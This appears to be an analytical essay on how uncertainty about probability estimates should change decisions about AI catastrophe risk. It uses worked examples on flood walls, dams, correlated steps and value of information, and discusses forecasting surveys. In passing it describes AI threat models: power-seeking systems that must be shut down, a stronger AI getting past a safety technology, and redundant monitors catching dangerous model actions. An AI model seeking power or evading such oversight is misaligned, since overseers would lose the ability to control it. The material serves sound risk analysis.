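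The defenders' case is weaker if they treat the mathematics as a guarantee, because ranking by posterior means removes the bias only if the prior is roughly right. Suppose the person in Askell's coin example who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely flips 100 coins five times each, and all the coins are in fact fair. There is a 96% chance that at least one coin will land heads every time. They will pick that coin and expect it to land heads 86% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. They have applied Bayes' rule correctly to a bad prior, and the more coins they try, the more likely they are to make this mistake.

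However, they could have checked their prior against the other coins. It implies that about 17 of the 100 coins should land heads all five times, but only about three will if the coins are fair. A large set of estimates can therefore show how widely the true values vary, which is much of what the correction requires. A funder comparing AI, nuclear war and pandemics has only three estimates, so they have to rely mostly on judgment.

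GiveWell, which compares many more projects, doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse and believes that its close scrutiny of the leading projects already reduces the problem. It does multiply its estimate for deworming by 0.13, because the case depends heavily on follow-ups to one experiment with surprisingly large results. titotal doubts that scrutiny is enough, but notes that a further correction for deworming would partly count the same doubt twice.

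Smith is right that a funder often can't justify a particular correction. But ranking the raw estimates is also a choice, because it gives every estimate full weight. That would be reasonable if the errors were tiny compared with the real differences between risks, but few people would say this about estimates of AI catastrophe.

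## Errors in the model behind the estimate

The corrections for noise and selection both started from raw estimates that were right on average. But a model's answer can be too high or too low on average even when every input is right on average. This happens when an input error in one direction changes the answer more than an equal error in the other.

### An uncertain scale

Suppose the highest sea surge of the year follows a bell curve, and a town's engineers estimate that its sea wall stands three standard deviations above the average surge. The chance of a flood in any year is then 0.135%, or about 1 in 740. But the town has only a short record, so the engineers may have the wrong standard deviation. Suppose the true one is equally likely to be half their figure or one and a half times it. If it is half, the wall stands six standard deviations above the average and the chance of a flood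 is one in a billion. If it is one and a half times their figure, the wall stands only two standard deviations above the average and the chance is 2.3%. The average of the two chances is 1.1%, more than eight times the original estimate.

The same uncertainty lowers the estimated chance of a flood if the wall is low. For a wall one standard deviation above the average surge, the estimated chance is 15.9%. Halving the standard deviation lowers it to 2.3%, while raising the standard deviation by half increases it to only 25.2%. The average of those two results is 13.8%.

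A short derivation shows where the direction changes. Let s be the standard deviation, K the height of the wall above the average surge, and z = K/s. As s varies, the chance of a flood traces out a curve. Where that curve is convex (bending upward), a rise in s adds more to the chance than an equal fall takes away, so uncertainty about s raises the average. The second derivative of the chance with respect to s is

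φ(z) × (K/s³) × (z² − 2)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first two factors are positive for any wall above the average surge, so the sign depends on whether z is above √2, or about 1.41. The sea comes over a wall of that height 7.9% of the time. Small errors in s therefore raise probabilities below 7.9% and lower those between 7.9% and 50%. With errors as large as 50%, the crossover is nearer 10%.

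| Estimated probability | If the standard deviation is half as large | If it is 1.5 times as large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135% | almost 0% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 2% | almost 0% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| 15.9% | 2.3% | 25.2% | 13.8% |
| 30% | 14.7% | 36.3% | 25.5% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

The correction could change the funder's choice. A 2% risk is too low to justify the catastrophe grant, but if the 2% came from a model like this one, the average of 4.3% would be high enough.

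Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, argue that every estimate has an error, that the size of this error is another estimate with its own error, and so on. In their model, each layer of error multiplies the standard deviation by either 1 + e or 1 − e, with equal probability. The standard deviation stays the same on average, but each layer multiplies the variance of the outcome by 1 + e², and extreme outcomes become much more common. The table shows how many times more likely the outcome becomes to exceed a given number of the original standard deviations.

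| Error rate e | Layers | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 1% | 25 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 3,347 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.74 | 146 | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| 10% | 25 | 8.64 | 5,321 | 3.62 × 10¹⁸ |

The 2019 paper swaps the labels on its two tables of ratios, and its text wrongly attributes the factor of 3.62 × 10¹⁸ to an error rate of 1%. With five layers and a threshold of 3, the paper's formula gives 2.74 for an error rate of 10% and 1.02 for 1%. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012) gives the same numbers with the correct labels. The largest factor is less dramatic than it looks because it multiplies the tiny probability that a bell curve puts beyond ten standard deviations. Even after the increase, the chance is about 1 in 36,000.

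All the thresholds in these tables are well above the crossover. Doubt about the scale raises the probability in the tails and around the peak of the curve, and lowers it in between. For small errors, the probability falls between about 0.7 and 2.1 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

Taleb and Cirillo explain the effect with an imaginary conversation about an event estimated to have exactly zero probability. The estimate may be wrong, and a probability cannot be negative, so allowing for error can only raise it. Likewise, allowing for error can only lower an estimate of exactly 100%. An estimate of 5% could be wrong in either direction, so we can't tell from this argument alone which way it should move.

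The effect of endless layers depends on how fast the errors shrink, if at all. If the error rate is the same at every layer, the variance grows without limit, however small the rate. But if the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance settles at 1.23 times its original value. Maurice's doubts about his arithmetic levelled off in a similar way. Taleb and Cirillo accept that people have to stop adding layers somewhere in practice, but think they should admit that the stopping point is subjective.

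This is consistent with the result that a mean-preserving spread in the probability leaves a one-off choice unchanged, because the engineers' spread is in the standard deviation. Their spread keeps the average standard deviation the same but raises the average probability from 0.135% to 1.1%, so the town should act on 1.1%.

Whether the estimate should rise or fall also depends on which quantity the engineers have right on average. Taleb mentions keeping the average variance fixed instead of the average standard deviation. For small errors, this lowers the crossover from 7.9% to 4.2%. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the crossover is 15.9%. A 5% estimate would therefore fall slightly with the average variance fixed, but rise if the standard deviation is equally likely to be off by the same factor in either direction. Saying only that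 the scale is uncertain is thus not enough reason to move the estimate either way.

Some models have no crossover. titotal's terrorism estimate extended a curve across seven orders of magnitude in death toll. If the exponent that sets the curve's steepness is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the chance at the far end is equally likely to be five times the estimate or a fifth of it. The average of those two is 2.6 times the estimate, whatever the estimate was.

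People more often estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by multiplying a series of probabilities, and few do it by measuring how far some quantity is from a threshold. Errors affect the two kinds of estimate differently.

### Steps that rise and fall together

Let A and B be the probabilities of two steps, both uncertain. The average of their product is

E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A,B)

E stands for the average. The covariance, Cov(A,B), is positive if A and B tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

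Suppose each of two probabilities is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, so both average 50%. If they are unrelated, the average product is 25%. If they are always equal, the product is either 4% or 64%, which averages 34%. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 16%.

These differences grow with the number of steps. With six steps of this kind, multiplying the averages always gives 1.6%, but the right answer depends on how the steps are linked:

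| How the six probabilities are linked | Average product |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% |
| All high together or all low together | 13.1% |
| Three pairs, with one high and one low in each pair | 0.4% |

Several steps in the argument for an AI catastrophe could share a cause. If researchers have no good way to find out what an AI system is trying to do, they are more likely to build one with goals nobody intended and to miss the problem until it is too late to correct. Good tools for inspecting AI systems would make both less likely.

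Many authors try to deal with such links by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. This works if they revise each later estimate to reflect that assumption. When all six probabilities are equal, the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the odds that the probabilities are high rise to four to one, just as one reactor's failure was evidence that its twin was unsafe. The second step then has a 68% chance, and the later ones have chances of about 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. The product of all six is 13.1%. An author who uses 50% for every step multiplies the wrong numbers, even if 50% is a fair estimate of each step considered alone.

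Bates's simulation removed any such links, though keeping each person's answers together wouldn't necessarily have been better. Someone who gives high answers at every step might have noticed a shared cause, or might just be pessimistic.

Positive correlation between risks lowers the total risk when a single failure is enough for disaster. If humanity has to get through ten decades with a dangerous technology, and the risk in each decade is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average risk per decade is 10%. If the risks are independent, the chance of disaster over the ten decades is 65%. If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance is either 10% or 88%, which averages 49%. The average risk per decade is 10% in both cases, but the total is lower when the decades share the same risk because more of the danger falls in worlds where disaster would probably have happened anyway, and a catastrophe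 that ends everything can happen only once.

Shared causes raise the total risk when a catastrophe requires several barriers to fail, and lower it when any one of several dangers would be enough. An estimate of AI risk may involve both cases if each of several barriers has to hold for decades.

### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of safety:

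- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make them so powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. The model covers a few thousand years, and destruction includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. The paper compares the situation to tossing up to four biased coins in turn, where the first head saves everyone. The risk is the product of the four layers' chances of failure, each given that the earlier layers have failed.

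If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. The risk is very sensitive to that chance, falling to 0.01% if each layer has a 90% chance of working and rising to 66% if each has a 10% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces its own difficulties, but they acknowledge some overlap. For instance, conflict between AI systems and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder. If those two layers' chances of failure are equally likely to be both 20% or both 80%, while the two plateaus stay at 50%, the risk is 8.5%. If all four layers are linked in this way, the risk is 20.6%.

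Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, gets a similar increase by looking more closely at oversight. The best way to control powerful AI systems may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems are themselves aligned. Grossi starts from a 50% chance that oversight works and divides it equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, only the second half remains, so oversight has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing. The risk becomes

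0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but a rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. The added risk is a third of the new total. Grossi then divides oversight into three parts, adding methods that rely on a successful ban. If alignment and the ban have both failed, only a third of oversight's original 50% chance of success remains, so oversight fails with a probability of 83% and the total risk is 10.4%.

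The original formula already allows for this. It uses the chance that oversight fails if the other layers have failed, and someone who puts that chance at 50% doesn't need to revise it. Grossi accepts the formula. The criticism applies to a person who has no idea about any of the layers and writes 50% for each without thinking about how they are connected.

The size of Grossi's correction also depends on treating all kinds of oversight as equally likely to work, which Grossi admits is controversial. If someone listed ten kinds, only one of which needed aligned AI, the same method would give a risk of 6.9% instead of 9.4%. We have good reason to expect some increase, but the choice to divide oversight into two kinds or ten is arbitrary.

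The failure of one layer can also make another more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the most likely ways a ban on AI research could come about. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody sees a disaster, so development continues, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed the first time, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. This kind of link makes it less likely that every layer fails, which lowers the overall risk.

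Grossi describes how trying to ban AI could raise the probability of catastrophe. After serious nuclear accidents, funding for reactor research dried up, which is arguably why many countries still run older, less safe designs. Similarly, a ban that slowed AI research without stopping it could leave people with outdated methods of oversight when powerful systems arrived. Estimating each layer separately misses this effect.

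### Missing routes to safety and disaster

The four layers may not be the only ways to survive. Grossi considers adding a fifth layer to stand for every possibility that nobody has thought of. If it has a 50% chance of working, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. Grossi then supposes that the fifth layer contains four separate routes to survival, each with a 50% chance of working if the others fail, which lowers the risk to 0.39%.

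Grossi concludes that we can't sensibly give a number, or even a range, for unknown routes to survival. People have often failed to foresee how a technology would develop. Engineers first built steam engines to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephones. Unknown routes could also depend on the known ones in ways nobody can estimate.

But the fall from 3.1% to 0.39% exaggerates the difficulty. The 50% for the fifth layer was meant to cover all the unknown routes together. Learning that there are four of them could be a reason to raise the layer's chance of success, but merely dividing the layer into four parts should not raise it from 50% to 94%. Someone who already expects to find four good routes should give the fifth layer more than a 50% chance now.

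Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that a list of survival routes gives an upper bound on the risk, because any missing route would lower the risk. The more common method, which Carlsmith used, is to list the steps that would lead to disaster. That gives a lower bound, because it leaves out other routes. Dung recommends using both methods. The bounds hold only if the probabilities in each list are right, so an author who overestimates every step in a chain can still get a figure that is too high.

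Dung thinks the four-layer model neglects a survival route in which there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the others. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are happy to count this as a fifth layer, and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. But they doubt that the true risk is much lower. They compare their list of layers to a list of reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because most people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has experience of how civilizations survive superhuman AI.

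The reply also mentions a disaster that the model leaves out. The United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI, without either of them ever building it. The model would count this as survival, since no AI system became extremely powerful. If there were a 2% chance of such a war in the futures that the model counts as safe, the total risk would be 8.1% instead of 6.25%. The figure from the four layers is therefore an upper bound only for the kind of destruction they describe, and a funder who cares about every catastrophe that AI might cause could need a higher number.

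*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for the more general worry that the whole argument might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A). In the paper's example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The paper concerns tiny estimates, which almost any alternative would raise, but Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt lowers very high ones. Whether it raises or lowers an estimate of 5% depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. Suppose the funder gives the argument for an AI catastrophe only a 40% chance of being sound. If the risk would otherwise be 1%, the total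 is 2.6%, and the funder should buy the vaccines. If it would otherwise be 10%, the total is 8%, and the grant is a better buy than it was at 5%.

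## Decisions that do not depend on the mean alone

In the funder's choice between the grant and the vaccines, only the mean probability mattered, because the grant removed a fixed share of the risk. Mosleh and Bier show that uncertainty about a probability can affect a decision when the expected result is not linear in that probability. This is true of many decisions, such as those where a danger may recur every year, a safeguard and its backup may share a fault, a grant may do more good at some levels of risk than at others, or the funder may be able to learn more before paying. In some of these cases the spread changes the probability of the outcome that matters, and in others it changes only which choice is best.

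### A danger that recurs every year

Suppose engineers are sure that an old dam has a 1% chance of bursting each year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so its chance of bursting is 63%. Now suppose they suspect a flaw in the foundations, and think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The mean is still 1%. But at 0.1% a year, the dam has a 9.5% chance of bursting within the century, and at 1.9% it has an 85.3% chance. The average of the two is 47%, compared with 63% when the engineers were sure of the yearly chance.

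The figure falls because the chance of a burst within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which flattens as p rises. Over a century, raising the yearly chance from 1% to 1.9% adds 22 percentage points, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% subtracts 54. The lower figure can change a decision. If the town could remove the whole century's risk for half the cost of a burst, it should do so at 63% but not at 47%.

As with the ten decades of dangerous technology, the total falls only if the unknown chance stays the same throughout. Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, separates that case from one in which the chance itself keeps changing at random. For the dam, the results are:

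| Yearly chance of a burst | Chance of a burst within a century |
|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% or 1.9%, redrawn every year | 63% |
| 0.1% or 1.9%, redrawn every ten years | 62% |
| 0.1% or 1.9%, fixed for the century | 47% |

A flaw in the dam's foundations lasts, so the bottom row suits the dam. The yearly risk from AI depends on technology and politics, which could change several times in a century, so a large cut would be harder to justify for AI.

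Myers demonstrated the difference by simulating a computer program that tries a rule 100 times, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. The scores cluster around zero if the rule's chance of success is known to be 50%, or if it switches at random between 25% and 75% on every try. If the chance instead stays at 25% or 75% for the whole run, the scores cluster around −50 and +50. The average is still zero, so someone who cares only about the average score can ignore the spread. But if a score of −30 or below would bankrupt the program's owner, the chance of bankruptcy rises from about 0.2% to almost 50%.

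Myers concludes that when a result can push people over such a threshold, those safely above it tend to be cautious, while those below it tend to choose very uncertain options. For an owner who needs a score of +30 to escape bankruptcy, the fixed but unknown rule is a much better choice.

Most published estimates of AI risk already cover a long period, such as the years to 2100. Someone whose all-things-considered credence is 5% for the century shouldn't lower it on these grounds, because the fall from 63% to 47% only corrects a faulty conversion from a yearly figure. Converting a century figure to a yearly one can also cause an error. If the engineers published only their 47%, a reader who assumed a constant, known yearly risk would calculate 0.64%, when the risk this year is 1%.

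The correction is small when the total risk is small. A known yearly risk of 0.05% gives 4.9% over a century. If the yearly figure is equally likely to be 0.005% or 0.095%, the total is 4.8%.

### Backups with the same fault

Suppose an AI company uses two copies of a monitoring system to catch dangerous actions by its models, and each copy misses 1% of them. If the 1% is firm and the copies err independently, both miss an action 0.010% of the time. If the miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and is the same for both copies, the figure is 0.018%. In general, the chance that both fail is

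E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

The variance, Var(p), can't be negative, so a spread around a fixed mean always raises the chance that both copies fail. The effect grows with the number of copies. This spread makes it 3.4 times as likely that three copies all miss the action, and 12 times as likely that five do.

As with the two reactors, one failure raises the probability of the next, here from 1% to E[p²]/E[p], or 1.8%. Howard notes that the same reasoning applies to coins, although people usually assume otherwise. Unless we are certain that a coin is fair, seeing it land heads should raise our probability of heads on the next toss.

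The company's credence that any one copy will miss an action is still 1%, but its credence that both will miss it has risen, which can change whether the company should buy a third copy. Suppose the company expects to face one action that would do $10 billion of damage if it got past every monitor. A third copy would prevent about $1 million of expected damage if the miss rate is firm, and about $1.8 million if it is uncertain. At a price of $1.5 million, the third copy is worth buying only if the miss rate is uncertain.

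A monitor with a different design might be a better use of the money. If its average miss rate is also 1%, but for unrelated reasons, replacing one of the two copies with it lowers the chance that both miss back to 0.010%. That reduces expected damage by about $800,000 without adding a third monitor.

### Work that helps most at middling risk

The funder's grant removed a tenth of the risk whether the risk was 1% or 9%. Some people who work on AI safety expect their efforts to make more difference when the outcome is finely balanced.

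The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains this through a dialogue about a company that builds trading drones and neglects security. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against success are more like a million to one, and that advice might improve them to 200,000 to one. The chance would be five times as high but still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or even 80%.

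The dialogue measures progress by the odds. Applied to the risk of catastrophe, this means that a small amount of work lowers a risk of p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%. For example, work that cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth would lower a 50% risk by 2.6 points, but a 10% or 90% risk by only about one point. The same work therefore does little more than a third as much good when the 50% is an average of two equally likely risks, 10% and 90%, as it does when the risk is known to be 50%.

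For the funder's 5%, the loss is much smaller. A sure 5% gives 0.0475, and an even chance of 1% or 9% gives 0.0459. The loss would be large only if the 5% came from a few very dangerous possibilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a 50% risk, with no risk otherwise, gives 0.025.

People who accept this kind of curve can still disagree about where on it we are. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety stops growing and produces no surprising new ideas. He thinks we could fail after doing everything well or survive after doing almost everything badly, so every improvement helps. He contrasts this with the view that we are doomed without a miracle, which would make most ordinary safety work pointless.

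The essay *Different senses of alignment by default* applies the idea to choosing between projects. It describes five views of how hard it will be to give AI systems safe goals, ranging from guaranteed success to a problem so hard that only drastic limits on AI development could prevent disaster. The author gives a little under 50% probability to the view that a special but realistic effort would be enough. The essay calls worlds where this view is true "affectable" and argues that they can account for most of the expected value of safety work, even if we probably don't live in one.

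Suppose, for example, that someone gives an 80% chance to worlds where the risk is 1% and a 20% chance to worlds where it is 50%. Their overall credence in catastrophe is 10.8%, but under the p(1 − p) rule, 86% of the good they can expect to do is in the 50% worlds. They should choose projects suited to those worlds while still believing that the risk is probably 1%.

Choosing such projects doesn't justify believing that the world is affectable. In the MIRI dialogue, the investor suggests assuming that the expert is wrong, since the project can't succeed otherwise. The expert objects that people who keep making such assumptions end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true have only a 0.8% chance of all being true.

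Other assumptions about how safety work succeeds lead to different results. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggests that each doubling of total effort might remove a fixed percentage of the risk. If that percentage is 10%, a doubling takes a 90% risk to 81% and a 10% risk to 9%. The average reduction is five points, the same as if the risk were known to be 50%, so the spread doesn't change the expected benefit. But nine-tenths of that benefit comes from the 90% case, which is a reason to prepare for the worst worlds.

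A project could remove a larger share of the risk in high-risk worlds if people work harder on safety, or governments accept stricter rules, when the danger is obvious. There would then be even more to gain in those worlds. The table compares a simple version of this assumption with the other two.

| The work lowers the risk in proportion to | Sure 50% | Even chance of 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), so middling risks fall most | 0.25 | 0.09 |
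| p, so every risk falls by the same share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p², so larger risks fall by a larger share | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The choice between these rows is a matter of judgment, because nobody can try the same safety project at several levels of risk and compare the results. Anyone who says that fragility makes AI safety work less valuable is assuming something like the top row.

The value of survival can also depend on the risk. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* outlines a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same extinction risk unless someone reduces it. In this model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Surviving this century is worth five centuries of value on average, counting this one, if the risk is 20% per century, and fifty if it is 2%. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points in the first case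 or one point in the second therefore gains half a century of value. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, halving a high risk is worth less than halving a low one. This argument holds only if the danger continues. If AI poses a one-time risk, followed by a safe future, halving a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk.

A high probability of catastrophe also doesn't show that any one person can do much about it. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an essay from April 2026, points out that a person's decision whether to work on the problem depends on their own chance of averting doom. The discussion of the essay includes a more hopeful estimate, on the grounds that most readers are only about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

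### Learning before paying

Wider uncertainty about a risk can make research into it more valuable even when it makes direct safety work less valuable. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million. If the probability of that loss is known to be 5%, the safeguard saves $5 million on average, for a net gain of $1 million. If the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, buying the safeguard immediately still gains $1 million on average.

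Now suppose the buyer can find out which figure is right before paying. If it is 9%, they buy the safeguard and gain $5 million on average. If it is 1%, they keep their money and gain nothing. The average is $2.5 million, so the information is worth up to $1.5 million. As with drug C, the choice changes while the estimate stays the same.

*Value of information in risk-return analysis*, a set of slides about biosecurity, gives the general formula. If B is the benefit of a policy and C is its cost, perfect information about the benefit is worth

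E[max(B − C, 0)] − max(E[B] − C, 0)

The zeros are there because the buyer can always decline. In this example, the first term is 2.5 and the second is 1. The next table shows how the result depends on the price of the safeguard.

| Cost of the safeguard ($ million) | Best choice without research | Value of research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy | 0 |
| 2 | Buy | 0.5 |
| 4 | Buy | 1.5 |
| 5 | Either | 2 |
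| 6 | Don't buy | 1.5 |
| 8 | Don't buy | 0.5 |
| 9 | Don't buy | 0 |

Research is worth most when the decision is close and nothing when both possible answers lead to the same choice. Howard's paper adds an upper limit on its value, because knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing whether its probability is 1% or 9%. In the $4 million example, a buyer with that certainty would pay for the safeguard only 5% of the time, which would raise their average gain to $4.8 million. Certainty would be worth $3.8 million, compared with $1.5 million for learning the probability.

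If the funder chooses the AI grant today, it will avert 5,000 deaths on average. If another week of thought would show whether the risk is 1% or 9%, the funder could give the money to vaccines at 1%, averting 3,000 deaths, or to the AI grant at 9%, averting 9,000. That averages 6,000, so waiting a week would save 1,000 more lives on average. If both programmes can be scaled down in proportion, the funder could spend up to a sixth of the budget on getting the answer and still do at least as well as by choosing today.

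*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that more precise estimates of AI risk would change few decisions. The author would want to fund every AI safety project they could whether the probability of doom were 1%, 10% or 99%, and thinks that knowing it is above 1% is enough to tell which actions help and which do harm. A better estimate would be of little use to someone with those views. It is more useful to the funder, whose 3% threshold lies between the two likely answers. It could also matter to a government that would accept a 5% risk from AI but halt development at 30%.

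### When to wait and when to act early

Research takes time, and the catastrophe might happen first. Suppose waiting for an answer loses a share d of the safeguard's protection. Waiting then gains $2.5 million minus $4.5 million × d on average, so it beats buying immediately only if d is less than a third. If all the danger is more than ten years away, the buyer can spend a year on research without losing any protection. If half of the danger falls in the coming year, they should buy now, despite their doubts about the 5%.

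People have to make some decisions before they have the answer. For example, Seamus Bradley notes in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty that people have to design flood defences before they know how floods will be distributed in future.

The buyer may be able to buy the safeguard now, do the research anyway, and cancel for a refund of half the price if the risk turns out to be 1%. They would then lose $2 million, but if the risk turned out to be 9%, they would keep the safeguard and gain $5 million on average. The overall average gain would be $1.5 million, which is better than buying a safeguard they could never cancel, and better than waiting if the delay would give up more than 22% of the protection.

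When the dangerous option is the one that can't be reversed, the chance to learn more about the risk is a reason to delay it. Suppose an AI company would earn $6 million by publishing a model that anyone can copy, with a 5% chance of causing $100 million of damage. Publishing now gains $1 million on average. But if further tests would show whether the risk is 1% or 9%, with each equally likely, the company could publish only if the risk is 1%, for an average gain of $2.5 million. It should therefore wait if the delay costs less than $1.5 million. The company doesn't have to raise its estimate above 5% to justify waiting, because it can still publish after the tests but can't recall the copies if it publishes now.

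The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. Purdue Agribusiness Review examined border restrictions meant to keep out the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals. If the fly would cause $10 billion of losses a year once established, each month of border closure would have to delay its establishment by about 4.2 months to be worth the cost. The first confirmed case in the United States came in June 2026, but Purdue Agribusiness Review argues that this doesn't settle whether the restrictions were worthwhile, since that also depends on whether the extra time improved preparations. Advocates of a pause in AI development would similarly have to explain what researchers could learn or build during the pause.

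### What would change people's minds about AI

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for the events that would be most informative about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). They asked each person for a probability of extinction, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

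Eight superforecasters quickly rated all 75 questions. The researchers then selected a small set for longer surveys of the same superforecasters and of 11 experts, each of whom answered only some of the questions. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. Each score below is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer to a question would remove on average.

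| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
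| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Both groups gave their highest score for 2030 to a question about AI systems restricting people's everyday lives. Among the later questions, the experts rated those about alignment most informative, while the superforecasters rated one about mass deaths highest. The interviews also produced better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. By the superforecasters' ratings, the interview questions about 2030 were nine times as informative on average.

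These rankings depend on very few people. One superforecaster gave the 2030 event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's answers account for most of the group's score on the question. None of the differences between individual questions within either group was statistically significant.

The experts expected to learn much more from events after 2030. Questions about 2030 scored 0.63% on average, against 5.9% for later ones, and the difference remained when the researchers left out any one question or respondent. If the experts are right, a government that waits until 2030 for warning signs may still be almost as unsure as it is today. It might learn more from deliberate research, since the survey asked mainly about events in the world.

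Several signs together could be much more informative. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four leading questions. On average, their probability of extinction would be about 11 times as high if all four events happened, and about a third as high if none did. Two of the seven had also roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey the year before. The researchers suggest that this could be due to recent news or to thinking through the combinations.

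McCaslin and colleagues call their measure the value of information, but it measures how much people expect to change their beliefs, which may not change their decisions. For example, someone might start at the experts' average of 16.8% and give a 46% chance that no capable, aligned system will exist by 2070. If that happened, they would multiply their estimate by 1.5, to about 25%. Otherwise, they would lower it to about 10%. If these figures applied to the funder's catastrophe, both would be far above the 3% threshold, so the answer to the experts' most informative question would not change the decision and would have no value to the funder. The superforecaster who might go from 0.1% to 10% would switch from vaccines to the grant and avert 7,000 more deaths. That has only a 0.5% chance of happening, so the information would avert 35 more deaths in expectation.

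## Which way AI catastrophe estimates have erred

A general rule of lowering fragile estimates of AI catastrophe would need evidence that they tend to be too high. Nobody can check this directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened and most forecasts span decades. Researchers have instead scored forecasts of AI progress and looked at how people's estimates of the danger change over time.

### The 2022 tournament

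The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps those two numbers, but it also counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is more than the swapped total of 80.) They discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons.

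In the AI questions, "catastrophe" meant that AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median probability. About 30 AI experts answered.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
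| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

According to the tournament's report, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, few people changed their minds during months of argument, even though the organizers paid participants for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broad differences in worldview that had little to do with AI. These estimates look more resilient than the Harvard audience's, but whatever the right figure is, at least one of the two groups is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

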